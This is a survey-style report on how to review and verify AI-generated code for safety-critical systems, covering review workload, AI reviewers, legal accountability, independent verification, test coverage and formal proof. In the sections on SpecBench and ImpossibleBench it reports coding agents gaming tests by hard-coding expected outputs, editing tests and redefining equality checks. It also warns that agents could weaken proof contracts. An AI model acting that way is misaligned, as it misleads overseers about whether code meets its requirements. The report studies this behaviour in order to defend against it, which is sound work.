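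Perry's result fits automation bias best, but it concerns people writing code with an assistant, not reviewing it. Singh's result suggests that complexity matters more than the label. To test the argument about vigilance directly, researchers would have to give reviewers a long series of mostly correct changes with a few planted faults, and measure whether the share of faults the reviewers catch falls over time.

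### Smaller changes and more reviewers

Singh's experiment supports keeping changes simple, and NASA's data support limiting how much a team inspects at once. But splitting the code into smaller changes does not reduce the total inspection time. At 250 lines an hour, 1,800 lines take 7.2 hours to inspect whether they arrive in one change or 25. Reviewers also have to check how the pieces work together, which is harder if different people approved different pieces.

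Changes are getting larger. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. The median is still small, but Hyrax reports that in Cursor's data, the share of pull requests with at least 1,000 changed lines rose from 8% to 13.8%.

More reviewers would help, but they would be expensive. Four inspectors who met for two hours every day could cover 2,500 lines a week. With preparation at 125 lines an hour, each would spend 30 hours a week on inspections, and together they would cover less than a third of the 8,600 lines that the average developer in Cursor's data produces a week. They would also need to understand both C and the system it controls, such as brakes or flight controls, and people who know both are hard to find.

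The alternative is to limit how much code the agent writes. A team that can properly inspect 2,500 lines a week would generate no more than that and use any time saved on requirements and tests. This gives up much of the promised speed, but it is the only option of these that clearly preserves the existing standard of review.

### AI reviewers that miss little

A second language model could read all the generated code and alert an engineer to possible faults. It would have to miss very few faults, even if that meant many false alarms. NVIDIA tunes its requirements reviewer this way.

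Suppose a day's 1,800 lines contain ten faults, and the AI reviewer finds nine of them but raises 90 false alarms. An engineer who spends five minutes on each of the 99 reports would need just over eight hours. This is far less than the 144 person-hours for a full inspection, but one fault remains in code that no person has read. If the engineers also read all the code, the AI reviewer may improve the result, but it adds to their work.

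The false alarms could also make people less careful. After dismissing dozens of wrong warnings, an engineer may dismiss a correct one too. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

Some commercial tools seem designed to show reviewers the most important problems rather than every possible one. Heander and colleagues report, for example, that OpenAI's Codex concentrates its review comments on the two highest priority levels. That makes sense for a busy web team, but a safety reviewer would also want to see the less certain findings.

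Several developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues doubted that AI should both write and review code. One expected the AI reviewer to miss a mistake "because it generated it". Another thought people would have to review the code and then the AI's review of it. A team that used the AI reviewer's report to skip the human review would have to qualify the reviewer as a tool.

### Reviewing specifications and evidence in place of code

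The most radical option is to stop reading generated code. On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, wrote on X that he no longer read any of the code his agents produced, arguing that this was the only way to benefit from their speed. He relied instead on strict constraints, including unit tests, tests written as plain-language scenarios, quality metrics, coverage measurement and mutation testing (planting small faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them). He had "very high confidence" in code that met all these constraints.

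Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, discusses this way of working and notes that Martin later backed away from it. Seemann's first reaction was that nobody can know whether code is correct without reading it. But people who read code also miss faults, and Seemann sees software engineering as essentially making predictions that tests can prove wrong. An automated process therefore only has to do better than people. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to this, but does not claim that it already happens.

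Some evidence supports moving reviewers' attention to specifications. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Inspectors found significantly more defects per page in requirements than in later documents, and the density fell sharply as the work approached code. However, generated code could have a quite different defect density, because people wrote the code in this study and earlier inspections had presumably removed many mistakes before they reached it.

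Specifications and evidence also take time to read. The engine-speed function has about ten lines, but its reviewer needs to consider a requirement, a unit design and four tests. If an agent writes hundreds of tests for each component, reviewers may be unable to keep up with the tests either.

The default value of 800 rpm shows both the usefulness and the limits of Martin's constraints. The code passed all four tests with full coverage, but mutation testing might have exposed the default. If a tool changed 800 to 900 and every test still passed, the team would learn that no test checked the value. Someone would then have to read the line and decide whether it belonged there. An agent left to fix the problem alone might just add a test that expects 800, which would make the unrequested behaviour look like a tested feature.

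Current standards allow unread code only in limited cases. At Level D, DO-178C does not require source code reviews, so Martin's approach could be acceptable there if the team met the other objectives. At Levels A to C, source code has its own objectives, which good test results do not satisfy. An applicant could propose another method, but would have to persuade the authority that it shows the code complies with its low-level requirements.

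NASA is more flexible in that it requires peer review only for the parts of a safety-critical project's code that the project's plans specify. However, its 2013 standard recommends inspecting automatically generated code, especially in safety-critical systems, because the code's correctness may be hard to verify. That advice referred to code generated from design models, but the reason applies at least as strongly to code from a language model.

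### Who is accountable for the signature

The FAA made clear in 2024 that the company remains responsible for its product. Voss explains that a California statute of 2025, AB 316, prevents companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A company can therefore be liable for harm from a defective program even if nobody was careless.

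The reviewer's own legal position depends more on conduct. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge describe the traditional legal question as whether the engineer failed to exercise reasonable care. Seemann imagines a judge telling a developer that the court cannot imprison a language model but can imprison the person who signed the release. Seemann's earlier blog post, *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, cites a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions scandal. That case shows that working for a large company does not always protect an individual, but it involved deliberate cheating, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat an honest mistake in review.

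A signature is easier to defend if the record shows what the signer checked, such as whether they read all the code against UD-12 or checked the test report. The time spent also matters. An engineer who approved 1,800 lines in an hour would have worked at seven times NASA's recommended rate, and would have trouble arguing that this was reasonable care. The managers who set such a schedule should also have to explain it, even if they did not sign the record.

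In Wu's survey, 46% of respondents worried that they would have to answer for code they only partly understood or no longer thought of as their own. Rahman and colleagues found that 29.3% of reviewers would pause an AI-written change because its ownership was unclear, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. A company could reduce this uncertainty by naming an engineer as the author before any code is generated. That engineer would have to understand the code well enough to explain it at the inspection, and someone else would sign the review.

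Seemann expects many people to take the risk anyway and compares them to drivers using Tesla's self-driving system. Denmark's traffic authority approved that system in June 2026 on the condition that the driver remains responsible.

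## When one system writes both code and tests, is the evidence independent?

When engineers cannot read all the generated code closely, they have to rely more on tests. A coding agent can also write the tests, run them and repair the code until every test passes. The team then has a complete set of passing tests, but the same system wrote both the tests and the code they are supposed to check.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

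DO-178C requires an independent verifier for some of its objectives, and for more of them as the software level rises. Rapita Systems counts 5 such objectives out of 26 at Level D, 8 of 62 at Level C, 21 of 69 at Level B and 33 of 71 at Level A.

IEEE 1012, a general standard for verification and validation, also covers the organisation that does the checking. It distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, as Sion and April explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). Technically independent engineers interpret the requirements for themselves. Managerial independence means the development manager cannot tell them what to test or when to stop. Financial independence protects their budget if the project runs short of money.

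People need these protections because authors tend to repeat their own misunderstandings, and managers with a deadline have reasons to accept a weak test. The National Academies' 1993 review, *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes*, reports that the US Air Force believed the mere presence of a capable independent verification team encouraged developers to do better work. But it also reports that the further the team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the developers.

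Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to AI. For technical independence, the verifying agent must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may run on a different language model. For managerial independence, the builder's software must not start, configure or stop the verifier. An agent that could rerun its own reviewer until it got approval would fail this condition. In place of financial independence, Sion and April require that the verifier's objective not depend on the builder's success. A separate AI session can start within minutes, so the delay the Air Force saw may matter less.

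### How an agent's own tests can mislead

The engine-speed function from the section on traceability must accept readings from 800 to 6,000 rpm and reject all others. Its four tests use 799, 800, 6,000 and 6,001 rpm. A single agent that wrote both the function and its tests could go wrong in three ways.

If the agent keeps editing the code until the tests pass, it may end up with a function that hard-codes the expected answers for the four tested speeds. The function would pass every test but be unable to evaluate any other speed.

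The code and the tests could reflect the same misreading of the design. Suppose the design said "between 800 and 6,000 rpm" and left out the word "inclusive". The agent might assume that 800 and 6,000 are invalid values, write code that rejects 6,000, and write a test that expects the rejection.

The tests could also omit something the agent did not consider. The four tests check whether the function accepts a reading but not what speed it stores, so they missed the unrequested default of 800 rpm. Even when the code is correct, a later change could break the untested behaviour without any test failing.

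### Passing the tests without meeting the specification

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents write code to pass the tests rather than to meet the specification. It gives them 30 large programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can see and run one set of tests, which covers each feature separately. A hidden set tests the same features in combination without adding requirements, so a program that meets the specification would pass both.

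The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. One database could join tables, group rows and filter groups, but not in a single query. It passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex produced a C "compiler" that was just a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

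Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between the two scores "reward hacking", but much of it may come from agents failing at the harder part of the task. A safety assessor who sees only the visible results cannot tell such tricks from failures. The gap also tended to grow with program size. At the 90th percentile, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

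Showing the agents more tests did not reliably help. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it on the compiler task by 25 points. Holding back a second set of tests at least lets the team see the problem, and would also have strengthened Kirchner and Knoll's cruise-control experiment.

Tests can be wrong too. If one of the engine-speed tests expected the function to reject 6,000 rpm, a good agent would report the conflict with the design and leave the code unchanged. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task. They told the agents to follow the task description and to stop if a test was flawed, so an agent could pass only by violating its instructions.

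GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set based on real, multi-file software projects, but only 2.9% of those in a comparable set of short problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a particular test and handled it as a special case. A few redefined the "equals" comparison so that it always returned true.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero but also made the agents worse at legitimate tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, but not from writing code that treated the test cases specially. In another variant of the multi-file tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help reduced its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. These language models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave better, but the precautions take little enough effort to use anyway.

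### Tests written after faulty code

Shared misreadings are harder to detect, because the agent may follow its instructions faithfully and still get the code and the test wrong in the same way. For *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written for small Python tasks, and kept the hardest fault to detect for each task. Each model then wrote tests, either in the conversation with the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description.

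Tests written in the new conversation detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. When the language models had both the description and the code, their tests were barely better than with the code alone, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code. Asking the models to reason step by step or to check their own tests did not solve the problem.

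*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) similarly reports that when language models wrote tests from faulty code, only about 3% of the tests exposed the fault. Many others treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

A team can easily avoid some of this dependence by generating tests from the requirement in a separate session, before the code exists. Even then, the tests in Konstantinou's experiment missed three quarters of the difficult faults.

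### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the figure is higher. For two checks with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *r* between their misses, the share that both miss is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

A correlation of 0 means that one check missing a fault doesn't change the probability that the other misses it, and a correlation of 1 means that both miss exactly the same faults. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

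| Correlation | Share missed by both | Faults left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The second check therefore adds much less assurance than it appears to. At a correlation of 0.5, it misses 10% of all faults but 55% of those that got past the first check.

Checks can be correlated even if the people or systems behind them never communicate, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose two checks always catch the easier half of the faults, and each independently misses 20% of the harder half. Each check then misses 10% of all faults. If the checks were independent across all faults, both would miss the same fault 1% of the time, but here they do so 2% of the time.

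### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The classic evidence for shared errors comes from research on N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Supporters expected the versions to fail on different inputs, so the vote would hide most mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 journal paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would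 have by chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting among three versions still helped. On average, a single version failed about 700 times in a million, while the majority was wrong about 40 times in a million. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, the majority would have been wrong only about 1.5 times in a million (3 × 0.0007²), so shared errors removed much of the expected benefit.

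The result provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process with classroom programmers, a small problem and too few acceptance tests. In their view, a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment that found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

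In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson said that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance cases, and that the UCLA programs were small too. The UCLA specification was longer, they said, mainly because it prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for the versions to differ. They also objected to counting identical faults, because different faults can cause two programs to fail on the same input.

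This is one side's account, but the last argument, that UCLA had not published the statistical test needed to show independence, is convincing. Knight and Leveson also cite *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which confirmed their finding. One of their critics, John Kelly, was on the NASA team. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the particular program they studied, so designers of critical systems should not assume it without further evidence.

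The experiment compared programs with one another, but a test with an expected result resembles a small second version of the program because whoever writes it also has to work out the right answer. Knight and Leveson cite later research in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who write test data tend to make the same mistakes as programmers.

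### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases.

More than half of the accepted versions never failed in a million cases, but the others often failed together. There were 429 inputs on which at least two versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

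Many of these failures had the same cause. The specification required each version to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one.

Voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. It removed most of the unusual mistakes but not the common one, so the worst groups still failed 419 times. The experiment used only one specification, which researchers have known for decades, but it shows that using a different AI supplier or programming language does not guarantee different errors. A mathematical proof should share fewer of a language model's errors because it works differently.

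Experiments cannot establish independence for the most critical functions, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At the failure rates those functions require, failures are too rare to show whether two versions fail together.

### Sion and April's independent verifier

Sion and April's October 2026 study tests whether a separate AI verifier finds faults that the builder's own tests miss. Their framework begins with four gaps between what people need and how the software behaves in use. The table gives examples of these gaps for the engine-speed function.

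| Gap | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: between the need and the specification | 6,000 rpm is the wrong limit for this engine | A person approves what the team must demonstrate |
| Conformance: between the specification and the program | The code accepts 60,000 rpm | Independent verification |
| Evaluation: between the visible tests and the specification | No test checks the stored speed | Verification tests that the builder cannot see |
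| Model: between assumptions about the environment and reality | The sensor fails in a way nobody expected | Evidence from operation |

Independent verification can close the conformance gap, but it cannot show that 6,000 rpm was the right limit, a judgment Sion and April leave to people.

The framework's main document is a verification contract, which lists specific guarantees for each requirement and the evidence needed for each guarantee. For example, a payment service might guarantee that repeating a request never charges the customer twice. A person approves the contract before any code exists, so the builder cannot adjust the claims to suit the program. The contract grows with the number of requirements, not the amount of code, which should make it easier to review.

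Verification has two phases. In Phase A, the verifier sees the specification and the program's interface but not its code, and writes tests that nobody may change later. In Phase B, it reads the code and adds tests for weaknesses it finds there. DO-178C prescribes a similar order for testing and coverage analysis. The verifier never repairs the code. If a test fails, the builder receives an example of the failure but not the test itself.

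Sion and April tried the two phases on three small Python services with ten requirements each: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session or GPT-5.5. Sion and April measured how many of 46 planted faults each set of tests detected. They also counted false oracles, which are tests that expect the wrong result, and the correct programs that each set would have blocked from release. The final column shows the count after they fixed an error in their test software.

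| Source of the tests | Planted faults detected | False oracles | Correct programs blocked, of 15 | Blocked after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 85.1% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Fresh session, Phase A only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 13 | 6 |
| Fresh session, Phase B only | 93.7% | 1.0% | 11 | 6 |
| Fresh session, both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% | 4 | 0 |

The fresh session with both phases did better than the builder on 11 of the 46 faults, worse on one and the same on the other 34. Most of its detections came from tests written before it saw the code. Counting each fault once per run, both phases caught 186 faults, Phase A alone caught 27 and Phase B alone caught 7.

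To avoid charging twice, the payment service had to recognise a repeated request from the same user, even after a new login. The builder's code did this correctly, but its tests never checked it, so they missed a planted fault that made the service recognise repeats only within one login session. The fresh session's tests had 10 chances to catch this fault or a similar one, and succeeded in 6.

Phase A also revealed ambiguities in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left open whether upper- and lower-case letters should count as the same outside the basic Latin alphabet. This question came up in most Phase A runs, but the builder never raised it.

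The error in the test software shows that this software needs checking too. Some tests were written to run several times with different inputs, but the software ran them without any input, so they failed on every program. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers first counted as invalid. The builder exposed the problem by rejecting the reported failures and correctly explaining their cause. Fixing it did not change the main conclusions.

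Even after the fix, the full set of tests from the fresh session would have blocked 8 of 15 correct programs. False oracles were rare, but one is enough to block a release. If 0.7% of tests are wrong and the errors are unrelated, a set of 100 has about an even chance of containing at least one wrong test. Someone therefore has to examine each failure and decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

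The study has several limits:

- The builder made no errors in its final programs, so every fault was planted. The study shows that the builder's tests omitted things, but not that a fresh session would catch a misreading.
- GPT-5.5 added nothing to the builder's detection rate, but this was the only comparison between suppliers, and it may simply have been weaker at this task. A different language model would be most useful when the builder had misread the specification, which never happened here.
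- The builder did not get the same extra effort. The verifier used 67,000 to 126,000 additional tokens (fragments of text) per service, and some of the improvement may have come from more work rather than independence.
- The verifiers worked directly from the specification, so the experiment did not test the verification contract.
- The services were small, and on equipment loans a fresh session did no better than the builder.

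These results alone are enough to justify using a fresh session, because it takes little effort. But they do not show that a fresh session could replace an independent engineer under DO-178C, especially one who would also have questioned the requirement.

### Structural coverage of generated tests

Tests can achieve high structural coverage even when their expected results are wrong. This matters most when a language model derives the tests from the code.

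Suppose the engine-speed function accepts readings up to 60,000 rpm instead of 6,000. A language model that reads the code might write tests at 799, 800, 60,000 and 60,001, with expected results that match the code. All four would pass, and together they would achieve full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC. A test at 7,000 rpm, based on the requirement, would reveal the fault.

In Konstantinou's experiment, a language model wrote tests either from the task description or with the faulty code in its context. Both sets of tests exercised about 95% to 99% of the code's lines, but the tests based on the description detected far more faults.

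*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) examines why high coverage helps so little. A test triggers a fault when its input makes the program produce a wrong output, but it detects the fault only if it also specifies the right output. Of 6,066 difficult faults, generated tests chosen to maximise statement coverage triggered 32.9%, and those chosen to maximise branch coverage triggered 38.9%. But they detected only about 1% to 2%, because the expected results were usually wrong. Asking a language model to write the expected results from the task description improved detection by only about 6.6%.

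These figures exclude the many faults that almost any test would catch, so they are a poor measure of how often testing works overall. They do suggest that people should check the expected results of generated tests against the requirement before relying on the coverage report.

### What mutation testing adds

In mutation testing, a mutant is a copy of the program with one planted fault, and a test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill, excluding any that behave the same as the original program.

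For the correct engine-speed function, tests at 700, 3,000 and 7,000 rpm are enough for full MC/DC. But if a mutation tool changes the upper limit from 6,000 to 6,500, all three tests still pass, because none of them checks the limit closely. Tests at 6,000 and 6,001 would solve the problem, because the test at 6,001 would fail on the mutant.

Mutation testing cannot reveal that the original code is wrong. If the code wrongly sets the limit at 60,000, tests at 60,000 and 60,001 will kill any mutant that raises or lowers it. The mutation score may be perfect even though the function accepts impossible speeds. In Hamidi's experiment, tests chosen for their mutation scores triggered 32.2% of the faults, no better than tests chosen for coverage.

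In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) studied more than 100,000 generated tests for real Java projects. Coverage and mutation scores were informative about the tests when the code was correct and the purpose was to catch later mistakes. When the code might already contain the fault, coverage was unreliable, and mutation testing did not apply because it requires tests that pass on the original program, which rules out any test that has already exposed the fault.

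Even when the code is correct, tests with a high mutation score can have important omissions. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests had a median mutation score of 95.2%, but they never detected the fault that made the payment service lose its record of a request after a new login. Mutation tools mostly make small changes to the code, such as replacing one comparison or number with another. To find a missing test for what happens after a new login, someone has to read the requirement and think about how people will use the service.

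## How far can formal proof replace testing and reading?

A test checks a program on one input, and even tests with a perfect mutation score leave most inputs untried. A formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Engineers have used formal proofs for decades on a few highly critical programs, but writing them took too much work for most others. It takes far less work with language models, so a team might now hope to prove generated code correct without testing or reading it.

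### A contract, an invariant and a proof

In deductive verification, an engineer writes a contract for a function, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets it. This invented C function returns the highest of several coolant temperatures:

```
int16_t highest(const int16_t t[], uint16_t n)
{
    int16_t max = t[0];

    for (uint16_t i = 1U; i < n; i++)
    {
        if (t[i] > max)
        {
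            max = t[i];
        }
    }
    return max;
}
```

The contract consists of a precondition and a postcondition. Because the function contains a loop, the proof also needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the test `i < n`.

| Part | Purpose | For this function |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What the caller must guarantee | `t` contains `n` readings, and `n` is at least 1 |
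| Postcondition | What the function must then guarantee | The result is at least as high as every reading |
| Loop invariant | What stays true throughout the loop | `max` is at least as high as each of the first `i` readings |

The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, `i` is 1 and `max` is the first reading, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose the invariant is true before a pass through the loop. If the next reading is higher than `max`, it becomes the new `max`, and otherwise `max` stays as it is. Either way, `max` is now at least as high as one more reading, so the invariant is still true.
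3. The loop ends when `i` equals `n`. The invariant then covers all the readings, which gives the postcondition.

The tool also has to prove that the loop ends and never reads beyond the last temperature. With three readings there are about 281 trillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a hundred per second would take about 89,000 years. The proof covers all of these inputs, as well as inputs with any other number of readings the precondition allows.

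The tool checks the precondition at each call to the function. IEEE SecDev's *SPARK Tutorial Slides* (2019) give the example of a routine that replaces one character in a five-letter word. The tool proves that a call to replace character 2 is safe, but reports a problem with a call to replace character 10.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

The three steps would be just as valid if a language model had written the function, because they depend only on the code and the contract. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because if a model invents a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

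How much of the proof the author writes depends on the tool. With Frama-C, a verifier for C, or SPARK, a subset of Ada, the author supplies contracts and invariants, and automatic solvers search for the proof. With proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle, the author usually writes the proof as well, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. A team that relies on the checker instead of a review or a test may have to qualify it as a tool.

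Engineers don't need to read the invariant or the proof, because mistakes in them cannot make faulty code pass a sound checker. A false invariant fails at step 1 or 2, and a true but too weak one fails at step 3. Engineers do need to read the contract, because a faulty function may pass if a language model weakens the postcondition. An impossible precondition, such as one requiring the number of readings to be both zero and positive, lets any code pass because no call can meet it.

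Agents that edit tests to make them pass could also edit contracts to make proofs succeed. Most proof tools also have a command that accepts a statement without proof, which people use for unfinished work. A team therefore has to lock the contract before the agent starts and reject any proof that uses such a command.

### From written requirements to proved code

The spec2code framework was an early attempt to combine language models and proof for vehicle software. In *Towards Specification-Driven LLM-Based Generation of Embedded Automotive Software*, Patil, Ung and Nyberg (2024) tried it on three C modules from the truck maker Scania. The modules warn of low steering fluid, switch on the brake lights and activate backup power steering.

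In the full design, an engineer writes requirements in ordinary language and contracts in ACSL, the notation that Frama-C uses. A language model writes the code and revises it using error reports from the compiler and Frama-C. Patil and colleagues tested a simpler version in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo could not revise their code. They tried every combination of general requirements, detailed requirements and contracts, and found that the models could produce formally correct code even without feedback.

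The modules were fairly easy to verify formally. The originals had 150 to 400 lines and no loops, so they needed no loop invariants. Patil and colleagues also used ordinary variables in place of the modules' communication with the rest of the truck. The results therefore cover each module's logic but not whether its inputs arrive on time.

Even so, people had to do much of the work, including deriving 32 contracts from requirements of varying quality. Because a contract can be incomplete, Patil and colleagues also compared the generated programs with handwritten ones, using a tool that looks for differences in behaviour. That tool can fail to match equivalent programs if their structures differ too much, and a new function would have no handwritten version for comparison.

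FORGE, the system from *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, adds the feedback that the Scania experiment left out. Claude writes Java from a numbered list of requirements. Conventional programs then extract a design model from the Java and translate it for three verifiers, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose because they look for different faults:

- Dafny checks individual functions against their contracts.
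- FDR4 checks the behaviour of the whole system, including whether controllers that run in parallel can end up waiting for each other forever.
- Isabelle checks that the controller can always continue from any state it can reach, and that certain conditions hold in every state.

If a verifier rejects the program, FORGE turns the failure into instructions for the next attempt. Wei and colleagues tested it on controllers for a small ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks. The controllers had 23, 51 and 81 requirements, and the generated programs ranged from about 220 to 618 lines.

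All 15 runs that received the verifiers' reports eventually passed all three verifiers, while none of 30 single attempts did. The runs that made repeated attempts without the reports all failed verification.

As with spec2code, the preparation took skilled work. The systems came from published sources, but Wei and colleagues wrote the structured requirements, the prompts and other supporting material themselves. The Java must also stay within the subset that the extraction programs can handle.

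FORGE's developers present not having to read the formal models as an advantage for users. This makes the system easier to use, but users cannot confirm what the verifiers checked. If Claude misreads a speed limit of 6,000 rpm as 60,000, the extracted model will contain the same mistake. A verifier can find it only if the property it checks was derived from the requirement independently of Claude's reading.

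### SPARK and GNAT Foundry

SPARK avoids the translation from Java because its contracts are part of the programming language. It also checks one routine at a time, using the contracts of the routines that routine calls, so a larger program doesn't make each proof much harder. *Tools for Space Software Development*, by AdaCore, the company that develops SPARK, places it near the bottom of the V, in detailed design and coding.

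AdaCore now markets a combination of SPARK and AI under the name GNAT Foundry. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, dated 26 November 2026, describes a system in which AI writes the code, SPARK proves it and the requirements remain traceable. The slogan is that GNAT Foundry "proves every line". This is the vendor's own account, and the slogan doesn't specify what GNAT Foundry proves about each line. SPARK can show that a line never causes a run-time error, such as reading outside an array, without showing that the line meets its requirement. To show that as well, SPARK needs a contract that expresses the requirement.

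AdaCore had a more modest result in another of its own trials, where an engineer asked AI agents to translate part of OpenUxAS, open-source software for uncrewed vehicles, from C++ into SPARK and then prove it. The translation worked, but AdaCore said the automatic proof went "not very far". OpenUxAS also lacked comprehensive requirements, which left little to prove the code's behaviour against.

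Language models can take over some of the tedious work of formal proof. *Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) explores using one to write the annotations that SPARK needs for its proofs. Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* describes sessions in which an AI agent worked on SPARK code. Most of the session time went on running the prover, which is probably much cheaper than running a large language model.

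### Proofs for 123 libraries

In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes how it and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The project turned each test into a theorem stating that, for any input under 64 MB, the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks.

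The usual comparison is seL4, an operating system kernel with one of the best-known proofs in software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the original effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude wrote about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4.

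The comparison makes the progress look greater than it was, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. The spoiler routine with the misplaced brackets would pass such a check, since it raises the panels in flight without any memory error.

Claude has also proved stronger properties. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to its published standard. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

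Google DeepMind went further with the code that protects messages in the app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of several security properties, including that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified code at the level of machine instructions.

Claude's library proofs also concern the compiled program, so they do not depend on the compiler being correct. This matters in safety-critical work because the compiler can add branches that source-level checks do not cover. Both projects covered processor types with relatively regular instruction sets. The x86 processors in most PCs are harder to describe formally, but Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

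### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out how an applicant can use proofs as evidence for airborne software. It predates language models but applies whether a person or a model wrote the code. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a false property as true, and the applicant must state and justify every assumption.

| Usual evidence | What a proof can do under DO-333 |
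|---|---|
| Review of requirements | Show that formally written requirements are consistent; people still judge whether they are the right ones |
| Review of source code | Show that the code complies with formally written low-level requirements |
| Tests against requirements | Replace some of them, if the proof also holds for the compiled program |
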